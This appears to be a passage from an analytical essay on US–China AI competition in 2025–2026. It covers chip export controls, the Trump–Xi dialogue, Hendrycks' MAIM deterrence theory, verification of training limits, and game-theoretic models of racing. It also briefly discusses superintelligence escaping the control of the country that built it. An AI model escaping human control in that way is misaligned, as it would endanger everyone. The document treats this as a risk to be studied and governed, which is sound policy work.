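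The plan contains about 90 recommendations. Most concern removing rules that slow companies down, building data centres and power plants, and selling American AI abroad while keeping the best of it from rivals. The plan has no legal force, so Trump put parts of it into effect through executive orders. In one, he told agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of power and to make federal land available for them. In another, in November 2025, he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to apply AI to the government's scientific data and supercomputers.

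The government funded Apollo, but private companies pay for most of the chips and data centres in the AI race. The government's main contribution has been to clear obstacles. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. Congress had been less willing to override state laws. That July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

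Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the bluntest case for speed in a strategy memo of January 2026. He told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He also wanted the military to be using new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This is strong evidence of racing, because Hegseth identified a safety risk and accepted it. But he was writing about how fast the military should adopt AI, and it is mainly private companies that decide whether to develop more powerful models.

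The Action Plan is more cautious in places. It recommends that the government test the most capable models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and pay for research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

### Keeping chips from China

Training and running advanced AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. Export controls on these chips are the main American tool for holding China back. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a steady expansion of the controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". Those fits and starts have been large since 2025.

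| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls some trained models | Tighter, mainly through third countries |
| April 2025 | The government requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump's administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
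| July–August 2025 | It allows H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent | Looser |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

The H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20, so the December 2025 decision to allow its sale to China was a substantial concession. The decision shows that the government cared about more than the size of its lead. Officials who favoured sales argued that Chinese companies would be slower to develop their own chips if they could rely on American ones. The government also wanted revenue from the sales. A consensus statement published by the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) treats the "chip tax" on the H200 as a sign that Washington is taking a more active role in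 strategic industries.

Few of the chips reached China. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported in September that the licensed chips were still not moving. Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply, in which he thought they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Because China had turned down much of the access that Washington offered, the looser rules had less practical effect than their terms allowed.

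### The November 2026 rule

The older controls applied to shipping chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies, including foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, while the largest AI data centres have well over 100,000 chips.

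The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so operators can't avoid it by spreading customers across several buildings. Suppose a company rents 300 H200s to Chinese customers at each of three linked sites. Each site provides about 4.7 million units, well below the threshold, but together they provide more than 14 million, so the company needs a licence.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. The stated reason is the risk that chips will be diverted. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

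One part of the rule instead loosens export controls by formally removing most of the Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The administration had already said it would not enforce that control, but its removal shows that American efforts to deny technology to other countries in 2026 focused mainly on chips.

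The rule's official purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce issued it. Treasury Secretary Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions but played them down after the rule came out.

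Its timing has several possible explanations. Lawyers expected the new Congress to scrutinize the administration's handling of chip smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive had also resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). These pressures fit the domestic view, in which policy follows scandals and rivalry between departments. But the government had wanted to keep the best chips from China since 2022, under presidents of both parties, so domestic politics explains the timing better than the aim.

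Companies that break export controls face legal penalties, but the controls are not mutual limits, because China gets nothing in return and the United States accepts no restriction on its own AI.

### Voluntary tests at home

In 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary evaluations of frontier models, the most capable models that companies have developed. Biden's order had made reporting compulsory for the largest models, but Trump revoked it with a signature less than fifteen months later, and a future president could revoke Trump's order the same way.

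The government can still use voluntary testing to learn what a model can do. Such testing does not slow a company that wants to go ahead, and it gives foreign governments no assurance about American AI.

### The meetings with Xi Jinping

Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping three times in 2026, and AI became more prominent each time. They first met in Beijing in May. Neither government's summary explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But a few days later, a Chinese spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

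Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments published accounts of the results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both. The accounts match on nearly everything of substance. The two countries would set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

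Neither version restricts what either country may build, sell or use. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the AI items seventh on its list. It also mentions a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs but notes that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

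The incident channel could help if an AI system did serious damage across a border and the victim had to decide quickly whether it was an attack. But the governments have not said what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government might be slow to report an accident that revealed what its most advanced systems could do.

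The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not defined the term. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

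Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day. He told CNBC that the agreement requires a human to be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and bars AI from acting on its own in "major military actions". The first commitment is broader because it would cover even a drone choosing a single target, while the second would forbid only something like an AI system launching a large attack. Later in the interview Bessent spoke only of major operations, which suggests the narrower meaning.

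Even the narrower version goes beyond Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Being "involved" could mean choosing the target or only having a few seconds to cancel a machine's choice.

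| Measure | What the United States has undertaken | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order on evaluating frontier models | To test models that companies offer | In place; voluntary for companies |
| Dialogue with China | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Established; not a limit on either side |
| Incident channel | To create a means of communication | Agreed in September; still being set up in November |
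| "Minimum guardrails" | Undefined | A statement by Trump, not a binding agreement |
| Human role in military decisions | To keep humans involved, at least in major operations | Announced by Bessent; no explanation of how it would work |

It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Both governments then promised a "next exchange", so they apparently counted those talks as the first. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying in November that the important work had begun with the creation of the dialogue. He may have meant a new meeting or only the agreement to hold one. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may also have served as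 the November exchange.

As of early December, the next scheduled step was a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month. The main known topic was trade, including a tariff truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

### What officials say about the race

American officials present the race and the talks as compatible. Berkowitz reports that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI. Bessent said American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using to break into computer systems. In his view, requiring a human to approve major military operations is unrelated to that competition.

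Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States also asked the G20 to leave AI alone. Xi has publicly favored going further. At the September summit, he urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's position does not prove that he cares more about safety, since a trailing country has more to gain from rules that slow the country ahead.

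Some researchers think it is wrong to describe the United States and China as racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government drive to reach superintelligence first. The "AI Plus" guidelines that China's State Council issued in August 2025 give this view some support. They concentrate on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, and aim for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. If widespread adoption is China's main goal, the two countries are partly competing for different things.

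The dissenting view also has weaknesses. A plan to spread AI through the economy does not rule out an effort, possibly secret, to build the most powerful systems. Some Chinese companies have also announced that aim. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

The dispute matters more for judging whether the United States is wise to race than whether it is racing. The United States can race against a rival that is doing something else, as it did when it feared a Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s. Hegseth's memo and the chip controls are evidence of what American leaders believe, whatever China intends.

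### Pressure to slow down

In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In the weeks before the September 2026 summit, prominent people in technology and politics increasingly called for tighter regulation.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

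A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its competitors, so people in the industry who want to slow down have a reason to seek rules that cover everyone. None of the limits in the table above would cover everyone. The export controls slow only China, and even a binding American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue unless Beijing agreed to similar limits.

In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In the elections of 3 November, voters sided with opponents of data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. The opponents' complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so these votes are weak evidence of concern about a race with China.

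Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same elections and will take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, especially on jobs, electricity prices and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer wrote that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures, though groups favouring safety rules did better than the industry's campaign groups. It also said strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.

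Domestic pressure may have encouraged Trump to talk to Xi about AI, but it can't be the whole reason, because the two leaders had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, months before the calls for regulation that preceded the September summit. The pressure has so far had little visible effect on the race. Trump restated his opposition to strong regulation sixteen days after his party lost Congress.

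## How far the historical record predicts American choices on AI

No one has yet forced the United States to choose between keeping its lead in AI and avoiding a war over it, but if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a rival eventually will. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The threat works on the United States only if Washington backs down or never makes the bid. People who hold the common claim about American behaviour would expect Washington to make the bid and not back down, so MAIM is the best test of whether the historical record applies to AI.

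### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from what other countries would fear if one country alone had superintelligence. That country could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond. If it kept control of the system, it could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, the system might destroy them. Both possibilities would give rivals a reason to stop the project early.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could stop a country's AI project, by means ranging from covert sabotage to open attack. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A country that expected its rivals to wreck its project would have little reason to start.

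*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The paper suggests the standoff is unlikely to last without help, and proposes that governments agree not to fortify their data centres. Its model is the 1972 treaty on missile defence, which it describes as a way of safeguarding mutual vulnerability. The precedent is weaker than the paper suggests. Some of Nixon's officials backed the treaty while hoping for better interceptors, and the United States left it thirty years later. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller attributes nuclear vulnerability much more to physics than to "any U.S. enthusiasm for being held hostage". Under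 MAIM, the United States would have to choose to stay vulnerable by leaving its data centres unfortified.

### The odds that Washington backs down

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives his confidence in each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
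2. China will then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives

$$0.7\times0.6\times0.6\approx0.25$$

or a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM works as its authors describe. The American record is mainly relevant to the third claim. Someone who concludes from it that the United States rarely gives up a contest for decisive advantage might cut that figure to 30 per cent, which lowers the total to about 13 per cent.

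The lost 12 points go to the outcome in which China attacks and the United States carries on anyway. By Delaney's figures, there is a 42 per cent chance that China attacks. If the United States would back down 60 per cent of the time, the chance that China attacks and the United States carries on is 17 per cent. If it would back down 30 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 29 per cent. China might foresee American stubbornness, which Delaney notes would make it less likely to attack. But to bring the risk back down to 17 per cent, the chance of a Chinese attack in his second claim would have to fall from 60 per cent to about 34.

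The 30 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the record can also support a higher one. The United States has been stubborn in peacetime. Reagan gave up a huge arms reduction to protect missile-defence research, and later presidents kept funding counterforce after several treaties. Presidents have been much more careful in crises, as when Kennedy traded away American missiles in Turkey in 1962 even though his nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. A Chinese attack on American data centres would be a crisis, which gives Delaney's 60 per cent some support. None of the earlier cases includes a rival attacking an American programme to stop it, so the record is not enough to determine the number.

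### The case for racing on and the case for a bargain

An American government under threat might protect its projects and keep going. It might think China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Officials who favoured talks would also have to answer accusations of giving in. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes RAND researchers on a more basic problem. A country that stops its programme to avoid an attack loses roughly what the attack would have destroyed, so it might as well take its chances and continue.

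The case for a bargain rests on the risk of nuclear war. Delaney doubts that the American public cares much about decisive advantage, but it would care a great deal about avoiding such a war. Most American aims are compatible with China surviving as a great power. If China feared superintelligence enough to risk war, it would probably accept limits on its own work in return. A president could present the slowdown as a decision about safety rather than a concession to China. Kennedy hid a concession too, by keeping secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

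Critics have also attacked MAIM as a theory of deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the development of advanced AI, tests it against seven conditions. Three concern the red line, the point at which a country would attack. It must be impossible to reach superintelligence without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to explain the line clearly and see when it is being crossed. The deterring country must also be able and willing to act, the threatened harm must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits.

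MIRI considers the red line the weakest part of MAIM. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without people. By then it may be too late to respond, and because companies approach that point gradually, no single step clearly justifies an attack. MIRI also considers the plan circular, because a country needs inspections to know when to make its threat but is supposed to use the threat to get the inspections.

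Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from racing for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that most forecasts give automated research months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that vague red lines can still deter, as with those against cyberattacks on the American power grid. They reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence that depend on retaliation, because MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. It therefore doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the attacker.

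MAIM's proponents concede some ground on the problem of a determined racer. They argue that threats would still be useful because the racer would have to spend money on protection, and fortifying its projects would show its rivals that it was dangerous. That may be so, but MAIM would then have made the race slower and more hostile without stopping it. They don't believe a country would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response, but whether this is true of the United States is the point in dispute.

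### Whether an AI project can be defended

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and cite the ambitious proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. These uses don't require AI to be much like nuclear weapons, but predicting American choices on AI from the nuclear record requires the two to be alike, at least in the features that drove American decisions.

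Defending an AI project is only partly like defending against missiles. A missile defence that let through one warhead in a hundred could still lose cities. An AI project is easier to protect, because an attack that gets through usually just delays it. MIRI expects sabotage to slow a determined country without stopping it. In the war games MIRI describes, each side regularly sabotaged the other and both kept making progress.

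How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. If the United States is six months ahead, a six-month delay erases its lead unless China pauses too. But Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own.

Partial protection is worth more for data centres than it ever was for cities, so the United States has a stronger reason to seek it. The American AI industry already has some protection because it is large and spread among several companies. Mueller lists hiding, hardening and spare capacity among the ways to add more, though an attacker can still look for whatever remains exposed. Nothing on his list would stop a large missile attack, so the United States would have to rely on the threat of retaliation to deter one. That threat is much less convincing against small attacks that China could deny.

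### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power dominate another. The leading country would have to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons in one strike or block nearly all of them. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. More capable AI would help with planning, but it couldn't supply test data that do not exist. The weaker side could also respond with decoys, better-hidden weapons and new ways to deliver them.

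Fearon argues that the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, even though North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. An AI lead makes a country stronger, but a rival that cares more about the outcome can still outbid it.

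Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a country might gain a smaller advantage, enough to subdue rivals in many disputes but not to undermine nuclear deterrence. Fearon's argument is less reassuring about this smaller advantage, because a country won't risk nuclear war over something it can live without. He also assumes that the weaker side has time to adapt. He thinks it usually would, since even a brilliant weapon design has to be manufactured and people have to be trained to use it.

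If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race. But whether the United States races also depends on what its leaders believe. Truman, for example, ordered work on the hydrogen bomb before anyone had shown that it would bring a lasting lead. Mueller makes the same point about AI and advises a leading country with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what the technology can do for its military. American companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because large promises attract investment.

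### A technology that could harm its maker

Unlike an atomic bomb, which does nothing until someone uses it, superintelligence might escape the control of the country that built it, and winning the race would then not protect that country. The closest precedents are fallout from nuclear tests and the 1962 explosion in space that disabled American satellites along with others. In both cases the United States accepted limits within a few years, although it had other reasons too.

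Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Manhattan Project scientists worried the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent if they thought losing would be almost as bad.

The size of that risk could change the kind of contest the United States and China are in. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Others, including RAND in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

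An invented example shows how both descriptions could be right. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 0, winning the race at 10, losing it at −20 and a loss of control by anyone at −100. Let $p$ be the chance that a race ends in a loss of control. If both countries race, they are equally likely to win.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | $0$ | $-20-80p$ |
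| **Country races** | $10-110p$ | $-5-95p$ |

The country always does better by racing if its rival races. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when $p$ is below one in eleven (about 9 per cent). The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma below that level, but above it each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Wagman (2026) likewise states in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained.

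Nobody knows $p$, and American officials disagree sharply with many scientists about it. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy memo treated moving too slowly as the larger danger. But according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September meeting. If that concern grows, American leaders will have a reason for restraint that was much weaker in most of the nuclear cases.

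### Whether each side could check the other

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in their "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look alike, and both are so widespread that an inspector would learn far too much.

How hard an AI agreement would be to verify depends on what it limits. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a National Institute for Public Policy paper, points out that the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email. No inspector could count such uses. Training the most powerful models is easier to observe, because it takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

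Daley considers an agreement in which both countries would have to declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories. The agreement would give warning without capping anyone's AI. Even this could run into trouble, because stronger checks reveal more secrets, while weaker ones leave doubts that opponents at home can use to demand stronger checks. Better AI helps inspectors find cheating but also infer things they were not supposed to learn.

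Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether the work broke the rules. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that would provide transparency with little loss of security, the combination that makes a deal possible. It would work only if both governments trusted the inspector. Martin and Kelly also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

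Dodge and Hochberg would oppose a deal anyway. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules, as they say happened with Soviet arms control. They also argue that China is behind in important areas, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. Their evidence of cheating comes largely from trade agreements. The cheating argument is strong against a treaty without verification, and the largest Soviet violation, the biological weapons programme, took place under such a treaty. The argument is weaker against limits on large training runs. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want to slow China by controlling chokepoints such as chipmaking tools, and a government that can do this must already know a good deal about who has advanced chips, which would help it verify those limits.

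A deal also has to give the trailing country a reason to sign. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. The Baruch Plan failed partly because Moscow saw it as a way to keep the American lead. An essay in Lawfare reasons that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, since the two countries can then reach powerful AI at about the same time. Daley concludes that a leading country that expects a lasting monopoly would not even want to give warning, because secrecy would be part of its advantage.

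Some contributors to the RAND collection want to prepare for a deal without assuming one will come. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies adopt standards that make military AI look different from civilian AI, which would keep mutual limits possible later. Miles Brundage suggests accounting for computing power, so that each side knows how the other uses most of its chips. He notes that verification for earlier arms agreements took years of research. The 1972 agreements were possible partly because both countries already had satellites that could check them. Preparing in these ways costs little compared with the race and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

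The United States could also try to reassure China unilaterally. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. The historical record gives little reason to expect quick results. Soviet leaders do not seem to have fully believed that Nixon had given up biological weapons, even though he had.

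### Companies and the state

In every earlier case the government decided whether to build the technology, because it was the main or only customer. Private companies now develop the most advanced AI and sell it to the public. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares their chief executives with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Both make decisions that could harm millions of people, though the harm from an AI model would come later and less directly, through people who misuse it.

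The government has shown that it can overrule these executives without a treaty or a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to the AI company Anthropic and demanded, in what Dodge and Hochberg call "very vague language", that it treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Anthropic withdrew two of them from public release. The worldwide shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

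That episode makes a government decision to slow down more plausible than the usual picture of unstoppable companies suggests. But the government stopped customers from using finished models, which is much easier than stopping a company from training the next one. Mueller expects companies to resist costly security measures unless they are convinced of the need, and MIRI points out that a government that fears falling behind may prefer to leave them alone. Companies now have some of the influence that the armed services had over earlier programmes. They also have their own customers and investors, so the government could not stop them by cutting a budget.

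LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that domestic AI governance is more urgent than international frameworks. Any deal with China would depend on domestic governance, because Washington can't promise that American companies will respect a limit until it has the legal power to make them.

### What a few linked cases can show

The record contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. The decisions on early missile defence, accurate warheads, Reagan's programme and Golden Dome were all partly responses to one another and involved many of the same people and institutions. If the United States had raced in six of eight independent cases, a forecaster who started by treating every underlying rate of racing as equally likely would conclude that there was a 90 per cent chance that the true rate lay between about 45 and 90 per cent. If the eight cases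 contained only as much information as four, three of which were races, the range would widen to between 34 and 92 per cent. Even the wider range assumes that AI belongs in the same group as the other technologies.

Most of the cases also involve one rival, the Soviet Union, which traded little with the United States and built its weapons in state factories. China buys American goods, makes much of what Americans use and has large AI companies of its own. The warship case involved several rivals and a trading economy, so it may be a closer match in those respects, but it is only one case, and the ships took three years to build in plain view.

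Hindsight also distorts judgements about whether a defence was feasible. The missile defence of 1972 looks infeasible now because the United States gave it up and nobody has since built a good one. If Congress had paid for it, historians might describe it as a crude but useful shield against China. People could judge the defence of AI data centres the same way, calling it feasible if the United States fortifies them and infeasible if it makes a deal. A fair test needs judgements that engineers made before the decision.

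Hatz reports that the researchers she reviewed similarly warn that history does not show what would have happened otherwise, and that the early nuclear age happened only once. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, adds that people find historical comparisons comforting because they already know how events turned out. The nuclear arms race is a comfortable comparison partly because nobody fought a nuclear war.

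Officials also make the comparison. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and that a congressional commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024. If officials race because they think they are repeating the 1940s, a forecast based on the 1940s may come true even if AI and nuclear weapons are not much alike.

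### What each view predicts

The three explanations of American behaviour lead to different forecasts for AI. The table lists the forecasts through the end of 2030, a period that includes a presidential election. A "cap" means a binding limit on a country's most powerful AI systems.

| View | Main prediction | If China sabotaged American projects | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | No cap while American leaders think they are ahead; they offer limits only where the United States is behind or has little to lose | It would protect its data centres and speed up | The United States accepts a cap while its officials privately expect to stay ahead |
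| Bargain | No cap until each side can check the other without exposing much; the first limits would cover large training runs | It would negotiate if neither side could escape further attacks and both could check a deal | The United States accepts a costly cap that nobody can check, or refuses a checkable one after its leaders conclude that neither side can win |
| Domestic | Policy changes after public shocks: a serious accident at home brings limits, and a Chinese success brings more racing | A public attack would make retreat very hard; a secret one would leave room for a deal | Policy stays the same through a serious accident, a Chinese breakthrough and a change of party in the White House |

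In 2025 the United States approved the sale of powerful chips to its main rival, which is some evidence against the advantage view. The guardrails and dialogue of 2026 don't yet test any of the three views, because they set no caps.

Continued racing without a cap would be the least informative outcome. The advantage view predicts it, the bargain view predicts it as long as checking remains difficult, and the domestic view is consistent with it if nothing alarms the public. Telling the views apart would require knowing whether officials had a workable way to check a deal and turned it down. A cap that followed a serious accident would also be hard to interpret. The domestic view would explain it better if the means of checking had been ready for years and the accident changed votes in Congress. The bargain view would explain it better if Congress was willing straight away but negotiators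 had to wait for a reliable way to inspect data centres.
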